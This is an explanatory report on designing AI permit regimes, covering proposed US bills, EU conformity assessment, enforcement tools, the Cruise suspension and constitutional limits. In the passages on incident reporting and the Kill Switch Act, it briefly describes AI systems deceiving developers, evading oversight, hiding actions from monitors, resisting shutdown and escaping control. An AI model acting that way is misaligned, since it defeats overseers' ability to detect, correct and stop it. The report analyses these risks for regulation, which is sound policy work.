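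Fixed rules are easier to apply because an inspector can check each requirement, such as encrypting model weights, keeping activity logs for a year or running a named set of tests. But the rules may soon become outdated, and a company can follow all of them and still release a dangerous model. SAFE would require models to meet safety standards that the government sets, whereas FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. How strict SAFE was would depend mostly on what officials wrote into those standards.

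The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill would have had officials score applications under a holistic rubric. Excellent security at Larkspur might then partly make up for thin evidence about misuse, and officials could weigh unfamiliar evidence without waiting for an agreed test. But an applicant couldn't tell in advance whether it would succeed, and a judge reviewing a refusal would have little to compare it with.

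Whatever the standard, the outcome often depends on who carries the burden of proof. In an ordinary permit program the applicant does, so if Larkspur's tests are inconclusive, it gets no permit. Under FRONTIER's emergency power, the commerce secretary must find in writing that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, so the same inconclusive tests would leave the model on sale. Rep. Celeste Maloy, SAFE's Republican sponsor, said in a press release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office that companies should be able "to show they've done their homework" before wide use. A statute could require that by forbidding release until the developer proves that the model meets the standard. If the statute only let the secretary object, the government would carry the burden.

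The law must also specify how much proof is enough. Federal drug law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which normally means adequate and well-controlled studies, but AI has no settled equivalent.

### Deadlines, silence and fees

A permit law must say what happens if the regulator does not finish its review in time. Under one proposed federal framework, CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block the release, and a developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, observes that the strength of such a requirement depends on whether CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The American AI Security Act's review by the National Security Agency has the same weakness.

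Under the 1938 U.S. drug statute, an application for a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA acted. When the maker of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, applied in 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, which kept it from taking effect. In 1962, Congress changed the law to require explicit approval. If an AI permit law also made approval automatic after a deadline, officials who needed more time would probably find reasons to call an application incomplete.

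If silence counts as refusal instead, an understaffed agency can keep a safe product off the market indefinitely. One remedy is to let the applicant ask a court to order a decision by a certain date. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026), the environmental permitting bill that Congress sent to the president in December sets deadlines for agencies and lets applicants sue if they believe discriminatory government policies are delaying them. Under a similar rule, Larkspur could challenge the delay, but it couldn't release the agent while it waited.

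Fees can pay for faster review. Drug companies paid about $4.7 million for each full application in fiscal year 2026, and in return the FDA agrees to target dates for its decisions. If the FDA misses a date, the drug is not automatically approved. FRONTIER's annual fee would be much narrower, since the July text ties it to the cost of running the registry, and developers would pay their verifiers separately. Jayapal's charter authority would fund itself from charter fees. An agency that depends on a few applicants for its budget may hesitate to refuse them, so the law should make the fee payable whatever the decision.

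Testing also produces information that officials should not publish, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. The July FRONTIER text would let developers redact published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, but they would have to describe and justify each redaction. The under secretary could see full copies, and verifiers' reports would be exempt from public-records requests. State attorneys general who sign up would also receive reports. If they thought a redaction to a verifier's report went too far, they could request a review, which the under secretary would have to conduct within 30 days.

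### Conditions on a permit holder

If Larkspur gets its permit, the conditions determine how it must run the agent. Security would probably come first, since a thief who copies the weights can ignore every other condition. Larkspur would also have to watch for misuse and report incidents. The July FRONTIER text allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement about one that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the earlier discussion draft allowed 15 days, and three of the bill's four kinds of critical incident don't require any harm: a breach of the weights, loss of control of a model, and a model's deception of its developer in ways that raise catastrophic risk.

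Reporting duties depend on how the law defines an incident. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the meaning of "critical" incident was still unsettled, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The FRONTIER text does not separately define "loss of control." It excludes tests only from its deception category, so OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face breach, which began in a structured test, as a loss of control. But a company's lawyers could argue that a model pursuing the task its testers set had not escaped anyone's control.

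The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to stop or shut down covered systems, and the Homeland Security Department would write the rules within 90 days of enactment. Larkspur, which runs the agent on its own servers, would need to be able to cut off customers and stop running copies quickly, and to practice both. A permit could also limit use, for example by letting Larkspur sell the agent to companies testing their own networks but not to anonymous users. FRONTIER's emergency orders could similarly restrict a model by user, purpose or means of access. Some proposals would also require permit holders to carry insurance.

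SAFE would put government evaluators inside Larkspur. Federal nuclear regulators similarly keep resident inspectors at operating power plants. Evaluators on site can see a project change direction months before anyone files a report, though they may also come to share the outlook of the people they work beside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a version of this on November 30, in which independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he also called for risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model and for government authority to block unsafe ones.

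Under SAFE's most unusual condition, CAISI could require a company to set and obey limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs might allow Larkspur no more than three times the training compute of its previous model. Officials could check that from records, but a better training method might make the new model far more capable without exceeding the limit. If CAISI limited test scores instead, Larkspur might not learn that it had broken the limit until after training the model. Amodei's proposal includes a simpler alternative, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor.

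The law must also say how long a permit lasts. Larkspur will probably replace its agent within a year, so an expiry date on the model matters less than regular checks while it remains in use. When the company renews its own permit, officials can review its whole record. Renewal intervals range from one year for FRONTIER's disclosure statement to 10 years for Jayapal's charters.

### Approving changes in advance

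A regulator can avoid a backlog of reviews for updates by approving some changes ahead of time. In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to do this for medical devices, including those that use AI. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their risks and benefits. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan.

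For example, the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for new brands of scanner. The plan could require the software to find at least 90 percent of strokes in a fresh set of scans, and only updates that met this threshold could go straight to hospitals. Adding tumor detection would normally require a new review, because the plan must stay within the device's intended use.

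Larkspur could propose a similar plan covering new programming languages and faster responses. Such a plan would work less well for changes that make the agent more capable in general. The maker of a stroke detector can measure how well the software does its one job, but further training in ordinary programming might also make Larkspur's agent better at breaking into networks. A sensible plan would therefore require Larkspur to repeat the dangerous-capability tests after each major update and to stop for review if any result exceeded a set level.

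### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider checks its own compliance before sale, which the Act calls conformity assessment. The provider then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark used on European products, and registers the system in an EU database. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, known as a notified body, particularly when the provider has not fully applied recognized standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the checks that already apply to the product.

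These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. The postponement gave standards bodies more time to finish technical standards that providers could follow, which were not ready by the original date.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider planned and documented the change in the first one, much as under the FDA's rules. Certificates from notified bodies last up to four years for listed uses and five for AI in regulated products. Providers must normally report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, and deaths within 10. The government avoids a queue of applications under the EU approach, but officials have little chance to stop a bad system before people start using it. A self-assessment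 is also weaker evidence than an official approval if the system later harms someone.

| Program | Needed before release | Who examines the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Regulator's approval | Independent verification organizations and the regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing against federal standards | Government evaluators inside the company |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Published report | Licensed verifiers, for very large developers only |
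| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Conformity assessment | Usually the provider itself |
| FDA, AI medical devices | Clearance or approval, for most devices that carry significant risk | Mainly FDA staff |

### When the duties would begin

Most of SAFE's measures would not take effect until 18 months after enactment, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, most of its requirements would not apply until January 2029, and developers might release several generations of models in the meantime.

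FRONTIER's verification would be no faster. The under secretary has 180 days to write licensing rules. A very large developer then has a year to hire a verifier, starting when the first one with spare capacity is licensed. Even if officials issued that license the day they finished the rules, the hiring deadline could fall about 18 months after enactment, and the first report might come six months later. The delay allows time to create the verifiers and many of the tests, which don't exist yet. A law could shorten it by applying simple conditions early, such as incident reports and security for model weights, which don't depend on new tests.

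### Is the science good enough for approval?

The main objection to an AI permit is that no one knows how to test for the most important risks. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's power over drugs, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government license that depends at least partly on the results. They argue that a simple copy of the FDA's drug approval system would fit frontier AI badly for four reasons.

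First, an AI product is hard to define. The FDA approves a particular drug for a stated use, but an AI model can do thousands of things, and its abilities change when a customer connects it to other software. Officials could narrow the problem by approving Larkspur's agent together with its safeguards, for named uses, with a change plan. But they would learn little from that about a model whose weights anyone can download and use differently.

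The second is Knightian uncertainty, in which people cannot assign reliable probabilities to harm. Drug trials produce usable numbers because researchers can observe enough patients. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a certain side effect, researchers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The same calculation for an AI safeguard can mislead. If testers make 10,000 attempts to get instructions for an attack and all fail, the 95 percent upper limit is about 3 successes per 10,000 attempts. With a million malicious attempts a year, a rate at that limit would mean 300 successes. Real attackers also keep changing their methods until something works, so the testers' attempts are not a random sample of what the model will face.

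Third, harm from AI can spread to people who never chose to use it. A drug mostly endangers the patient who takes it, but a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers endangers everyone in the hospital. A trial with willing users would not measure that danger. The risk to outsiders seems to me a reason to require approval, because users' caution can't protect them. It also means an AI regulator needs different evidence from a drug regulator.

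Several organizations share responsibility for an AI system, including the developer, the cloud provider and the businesses that build on the model, and one permit holder may not control what the others do. Higgins's approach deals with this by requiring each operator to have its own permit, but it would mean many more applications. Carpenter and Ezell leave approval regulation open and suggest that governments learn from lighter forms of AI regulation while evaluation methods improve.

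The FDA's history suggests that Congress need not wait for the science. The agency began reviewing the safety of new drugs in 1938, ten years before British researchers published the streptomycin trial that is often regarded as the first modern randomized trial. The legal requirement gave companies a reason to produce better evidence, and the agency raised its expectations as methods improved. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023) also draws on the FDA's experience and argues that developers of foundation models should carry the burden of proving safety.

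That reply works better for some standards than for others. A regulator can already check whether Larkspur protects its weights and is able to shut down its agent. It can also ask for good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which requires a thorough search but no estimate of how often an attacker would succeed. Once a model has the ability, its developer must rely on safeguards, and the evidence becomes much weaker. FRONTIER's comparison of benefits with catastrophic risk depends on the kind of probability that current tests are worst at estimating. An early permit law would do better to set requirements that officials can verify, and to have them refuse approval when a model's dangerous abilities exceed what its safeguards can be shown to contain.

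### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose another answer to the shortage of expertise. The government would choose the outcomes, and private regulators would work out how to reach them. The government would license these regulators, and each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would compete to offer cheaper or better methods, while officials would check the results and suspend or revoke the licenses of regulators that fail.

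Suppose the government decides that a type of customer-service agent may disclose private data in no more than one conversation per million. One private regulator might inspect the agent's code before release, while another might monitor live conversations and pause the agent when something looks wrong. Officials could count the disclosures, so they would not have to decide which method was better.

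FRONTIER's licensed verifiers resemble these private regulators, and some people who work on AI oversight support the idea. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Andrew Freedman, who leads the nonprofit Fathom, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes", according to Capitol Releases. But the outcome FRONTIER is meant to prevent is a catastrophe, and a verifier might approve careless developers for years before one happened. Revoking its license then would be of little use. Officials would need earlier signs of failure, such as near misses or problems that a second team found after the first had approved a model.

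Competition can also reward leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the issuers of the mortgage securities they rated, and many top-rated securities later collapsed. An AI developer that can choose its regulator has a similar reason to prefer one that approves quickly. Hadfield and Clark's proposal depends on the government overseeing the private regulators well enough to prevent this. Such oversight takes fewer officials than testing every model, but the officials need to know enough to recognize when a regulator has approved a model it should have refused.

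## How would a permit be enforced, suspended or revoked?

A permit condition matters only if officials can detect violations and respond in a way the company wants to avoid. Suppose Larkspur's permit requires it to repeat its dangerous-capability tests after each major update, and the company skips them to release a new version a month early. The regulator could respond with anything from a request for records to a criminal case. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, advises regulators to start with persuasion and escalate only if a company fails to cooperate. It ranks revoking a license as the most severe sanction, above criminal penalties.

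### From inspection to prosecution

The mildest tool is a demand for information. Officials can ask for test logs, visit the company or question its employees under oath. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Homeland Security Department issue subpoenas and investigate in the United States and abroad. Unannounced visits raise a constitutional problem, because the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. The exceptions cover a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing, and AI may not qualify. If Larkspur's permit included an agreement to accept inspections, refusing one would breach the permit.

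Once inspectors find that Larkspur has not run the tests, the regulator can order it to run them by a certain date and to offer the previous version in the meantime. The order is easy to defend when the permit names the tests. If the permit asks only for "adequate" testing, Larkspur can argue that it already complied.

Daily fines make delay more expensive. The FRONTIER Act would allow the U.S. attorney general or a participating state attorney general to seek up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). State laws on frontier AI cap total liability for an incident at between $1 million and $3 million, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, which discussed an earlier draft of the act with the same daily fine. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day,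 which leaves little room for leniency toward a company that makes an honest mistake.

The Kill Switch Act allows fines of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions, such as the duty to obey a shutdown order. When setting a fine, Homeland Security must consider whether the company acted in good faith and whether it disclosed the violation itself. A trivial violation that the company corrects within 30 days of discovery doesn't count.

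Suspension stops the activity temporarily, while revocation ends the permission and forces the company to apply again. Larkspur could comply within hours, but its customers might have more trouble, particularly a hospital or power company that relies on the agent. The Kill Switch Act would direct officials to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and to consider requiring companies to prepare backups, including earlier versions of the system. Suspending or revoking a permit doesn't help much once a developer has published a model's weights.

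The government cannot revoke a permit from a company that never applied for one, so it needs an injunction, a court order that a judge can enforce with fines or jail for contempt. Under the Kill Switch Act, the attorney general could seek an injunction before a violation if Homeland Security believed that one was about to occur.

Criminal penalties require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and usually proof that the accused knew what they were doing. So they work better against lying to the regulator or defying an order than against careless testing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that did not comply with the commerce secretary's order to suspend or restrict its AI development could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN.

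### Finding the breach

All these tools depend on detecting violations, and developers hold much of the evidence about their models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give a developer seven days to report that a model appears to be evading human oversight, deceiving evaluators or getting around safeguards, counted from when the developer knows or reasonably believes that this has happened. A developer that monitors its models poorly would therefore have less to report, and a model that successfully deceived its developer might never be reported.

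Better models may make this worse. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. A permit can reduce the problem by making monitoring a separate condition. An inspector may be unable to tell whether a model has hidden something, but can easily check whether Larkspur kept its activity logs and whether anyone read them.

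Employees could also report violations. According to Broadband Breakfast, a whistleblower bill from Rep. Jay Obernolte has been in a House committee since May 2025, and the committee has not held a session to amend and vote on it. SAFE's resident evaluators would probably notice skipped tests without an employee having to risk their job.

Officials must also be able to act on what they learn. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that the FRONTIER Act would let the government learn a lot but act only on large events. If Larkspur's agent deceived its engineers, officials would learn of it within days from the company's report, but the commerce secretary could not suspend the agent without finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

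### Why losing a permit can deter more than a fine

Larkspur earns about $3 billion a year, or $8.2 million a day. Suppose a permit condition costs it $100 million a year to follow, and officials have a one-in-five chance of discovering a breach that lasts a year. A fine of $1 million a day would total $365 million, but the expected fine would be $73 million, so breaking the condition would be cheaper than following it. If officials also suspended the permit for 60 days, Larkspur would lose about $493 million in sales. That would raise the expected cost of a breach by about $99 million, to $172 million, making compliance cheaper.

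Lost sales overstate the immediate loss because some of Larkspur's costs would also fall, but customers who switch to a rival during a suspension may never return. The loss from a suspension also grows with the company, whereas a fixed daily fine matters less each year if revenue is rising quickly. A start-up that cannot pay a fine can still lose its permission to operate.

Officials may be reluctant to revoke the permit of one of a handful of frontier developers, because doing so could interrupt thousands of businesses. The developer would know that, which weakens the threat. A threat to suspend the permit for a week, or to order the withdrawal of one dangerous feature, is more credible.

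### Cruise in California

California's action against Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, shows how quickly a permit regulator can act. Cruise needed permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to test and deploy driverless cars, and from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers.

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said the video it saw there ended at the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later concluded that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video, that a poor internet connection had probably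 interfered, and that nobody had told the officials about the dragging.

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless-testing permits on October 24, effective immediately and with no end date. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a person at the wheel. The Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's permits the same day.

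Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, although California's order had no force in other states. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

The fines were small by comparison, about $2.1 million in all. Cruise paid $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to federal road-safety regulators, and $500,000 to settle a federal criminal charge over a false report. The suspension stopped the cars at once, months before the fines. It was not the only cause of Cruise's collapse, since the crash also damaged public trust and the business was already losing a great deal of money.

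The DMV took 22 days to act, mostly because it did not have the full video at first. Once it did, it could judge the danger from a few seconds of footage. An AI regulator will rarely have evidence that clear, and an AI developer will have more opportunities to mislead officials about its model's behavior. A permit law could therefore let officials suspend a permit for failure to disclose, even if they cannot yet prove that the model is unsafe.

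### Who could halt a model

| Proposal | Who could halt a model | Required showing |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by withholding approval | None before release, which is unlawful without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce secretary | Unacceptable danger to block a release; serious and immediate danger for an emergency order |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Commerce secretary | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
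| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security secretary | A covered incident has already occurred |
| AEGIS draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |

Of the bills that let a model proceed by default, SAFE gives the commerce secretary the most room to act. As Hashim and colleagues describe the bill, a release only has to seem unacceptably dangerous for the secretary to act. The emergency power has a narrower purpose. In a press release, Rep. Sara Jacobs described it as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and the sponsors promised due process along with it.

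Under the Kill Switch Act, the incident could be an unintended act by a system that killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in economic damage. It could also be a system resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or escaping control, even if no one is hurt. The bill defines loss of control to include a system pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could cover a customer-service agent that starts offering unauthorized discounts. The secretary's response must be proportionate, which limits the harm from such a broad definition.

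The same bill is also narrow in that Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after an incident. If tests showed that Larkspur's agent could help someone attack a power grid, that ability would not be an incident, and the department would have to wait until someone used it or the agent misbehaved. Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) nevertheless describes the bill as also addressing deployed models with insufficient guardrails.

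A company that received an order would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Homeland Security would check compliance through an audit, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

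In September 2026, Senate negotiators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were considering a similar power, according to Stan (2026) in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*. It would let the government block certain unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have.

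### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's AEGIS draft, which Politico published in October, would leave the final decision on suspending a model to a judge. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft covers imminent risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could then go to court. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

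Critics argue that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, and the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

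The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that the draft probably makes a suspension order harder to get than under existing law. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This matters because evaluators' reports are one of the main ways the department would learn of a risk.

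Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" overall and said it went further than other frontier labs had, though he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved, since the Trump administration had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A company spokesperson said the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections. Amodei's legislative outline, which came six weeks after the leak, did include government authority to block unsafe models.

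The requirement that the risk be imminent seems a bigger problem than the one Calvin raises about what the judge must weigh. A judge who has found an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths already has the public danger in mind. But if Larkspur's agent could help design a biological weapon, an attack might still be a year away, and the department would struggle to prove it was imminent before someone had started preparing one. Involving a court need not cause much delay, since federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within a day. Congress could keep the judge as a check on political abuse and relax the standard, for instance by requiring proof of a dangerous ability and inadequate safeguards.

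### Notice and hearings

Before taking a permit away, a federal agency must already, under section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act, give the holder written notice of the facts that may justify the action and a chance to show or achieve compliance. The Act's definition of a license includes permits, registrations and charters, so the rule would apply to most of these programs unless Congress wrote a different one. If Larkspur skipped its tests by mistake, it would normally get a chance to run them before losing its permit.

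The rule has exceptions for willful violations and for cases where public health, interest or safety requires faster action. A regulator that found evidence of a serious danger could suspend a permit immediately. Section 558(c) also keeps an existing permit for a continuing activity in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application, so a regulator could not end Larkspur's permit by delaying that decision.

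The Constitution adds a second limit. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a state could not take away a driver's license after an accident without a fair procedure, because people come to depend on their licenses. The hearing can sometimes come after the suspension. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Court accepted the suspension without a prior hearing but faulted the state for not guaranteeing a prompt one afterward.

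Refusing a permit is easier than revoking one, because a first-time applicant usually has a weaker claim to a permit than an existing holder. Regulators who expect trouble with a new kind of model therefore have a reason to issue short-term permits or approve limited uses first.

### Juries and civil fines

Some fines face a different limit, the right to a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a $300,000 penalty that the Securities and Exchange Commission had imposed for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Court held, six to three, that the defendants had a right to a jury in federal court, because the penalty was meant to punish and the claim resembled an ordinary fraud lawsuit. The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let the government impose workplace-safety fines without a jury.

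Fines for breaking AI permit conditions could resemble either case. A fine for breaking a rule that Larkspur must be able to shut down its agent looks like a workplace-safety fine, while a fine for lying in an application looks like a penalty for fraud. A condition requiring reasonable care is harder to classify because it resembles negligence. Partly for that reason, the federal appeals court in New Orleans threw out a $57 million Federal Communications Commission fine against AT&T over customers' location data in 2025. Another appeals court upheld a similar fine against Verizon, which could have refused to pay and had a jury trial when the government sued to collect. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to resolve the disagreement.

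The Kill Switch Act is open to this kind of challenge because Homeland Security would impose the fines itself after offering a hearing. A statute can avoid the problem by requiring the government to sue for fines in federal court, as the FRONTIER Act appears to do by relying on attorneys general. Lawsuits are slower, though, and an agency with limited staff would bring fewer cases.

*Jarkesy* was about money penalties, and courts have long let agencies withdraw permits through their own proceedings. An AI regulator might therefore need a jury to fine Larkspur $1 million but not to suspend a product that earns $8.2 million a day. Officials who can't easily collect a modest fine may suspend products for breaches that don't deserve it, or leave those breaches unpunished.

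## Does US law allow the government to require permits for AI?

Congress has the power to require permits for AI. It already uses its constitutional power over interstate commerce to make companies get federal approval before they sell a new drug or run a nuclear reactor. State legislatures could require permits too, unless federal law displaces theirs. But no current statute gives a federal agency general authority to approve AI models, so a president who wanted a permit program without a new law would have to base it on laws Congress passed for other purposes. Any program would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, because many AI models produce text.

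### Powers in existing statutes

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that agencies could already carry out parts of a licensing program for AI hardware and for the creation and release of frontier models, but not the full program.

The institute's most promising candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president collect information from industry, make companies fill government orders first, and allocate materials for national defense. In 2023, President Biden used the information power to make developers report on the training and safety tests of their largest models, in an executive order that President Trump later revoked. The government could get closer to a permit by allocating AI chips only to companies that met safety conditions. The institute thinks this unlikely because no president has used the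 allocation power since the Cold War ended.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, doubt that the Defense Production Act could support a permit at all. The act's purpose is to secure supplies for defense, and an order keeping a model off the market would do the opposite. Model weights are also hard to describe as a scarce material, because anyone who has them can copy them. The institute finds a similar objection to Biden's reporting rule weak, but a reporting requirement restricts a company much less than a ban on releasing a model. A permit program based on the act would also depend on repeated renewals by Congress, which in December 2025 extended the act only to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

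The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. A president might use it to make American AI labs pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions overseas. But the act exempts "informational materials", which might include model weights, and it does not cover purely domestic sales. Courts have also become less willing to read it broadly. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the power to "regulate" imports did not include the power to impose tariffs.

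The president can also attach conditions to federal purchases, and the institute thinks courts would probably accept one that required AI contractors to have their models reviewed before release. A company could avoid the condition by giving up federal business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat a careless release as an unfair business practice, then settle with the developer on terms such as regular outside audits. But it would have to proceed one company at a time, and it has little experience with threats such as biological weapons.

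### Why a full program needs Congress

The main obstacle to combining these powers into a permit program is the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to point to clear authorization from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" in the Clean Air Act to try to move power companies from coal toward gas, wind and solar energy. The Supreme Court held that the phrase was not clear enough to support such a large change in the energy market.

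Mark and Scher have no doubt that an AI permit requirement would raise a major question, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone. The Defense Production Act's references to promoting national defense are at least as vague as the phrase the Supreme Court found insufficient in *West Virginia*. The force of the major questions doctrine is unsettled. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes a sharp split over it among the six justices who voted against the tariffs, but all six agreed that the statute's text did not permit tariffs. A company challenging an improvised permit program could therefore win without the doctrine, by persuading judges that the text of the statute behind the program does not authorize it.

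The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) would still matter after Congress passed a permit law. It ended the forty-year-old *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. For example, a permit law might leave unclear whether the original training run counts toward the total for the small legal-software firm that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model. Under *Chevron*, a court would probably have accepted the regulator's answer, but now it would decide the question itself. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, so a permit law should say which definitions it leaves to the regulator.

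Mark and Scher also worry that rulemaking is too slow. Before an agency issues an important rule, White House officials may take up to 90 days to review the draft. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. A separate law on government paperwork could add months each time the agency wanted to ask developers new questions. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this process.

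Public comment would delay the standards more than individual applications, which officials could decide under existing rules. Comments also help an agency defend a rule, because a court can strike it down if the agency ignored an important part of the problem. A better compromise might let the regulator update test methods quickly but require the full procedure for changes to who needs a permit.

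### Is an AI model speech?

The First Amendment protects some computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules required a license because the government grouped encryption software with weapons. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held, 2–1, that the rules violated the First Amendment because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding precedent. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing took place.

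Later courts agreed that code can be speech but allowed the government to regulate what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the appeals court in New York upheld an order against a magazine publisher who had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The court found that the law targeted the program's function and not any idea in it. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the same court had upheld a requirement that the sellers of a futures-trading program register with a federal regulator. The sellers had told customers to follow the program's signals without using their own judgment.

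Mark and Scher conclude from such cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train models, but not the weights. Engineers write, read and debate the algorithms, whereas nobody can read the weights, which are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine. This conclusion would help the government defend a law that required permits to release open weights. Developers would reply, however, that weights exist to produce text. The government could not justify licensing printing presses on the ground that nobody reads a press, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used.

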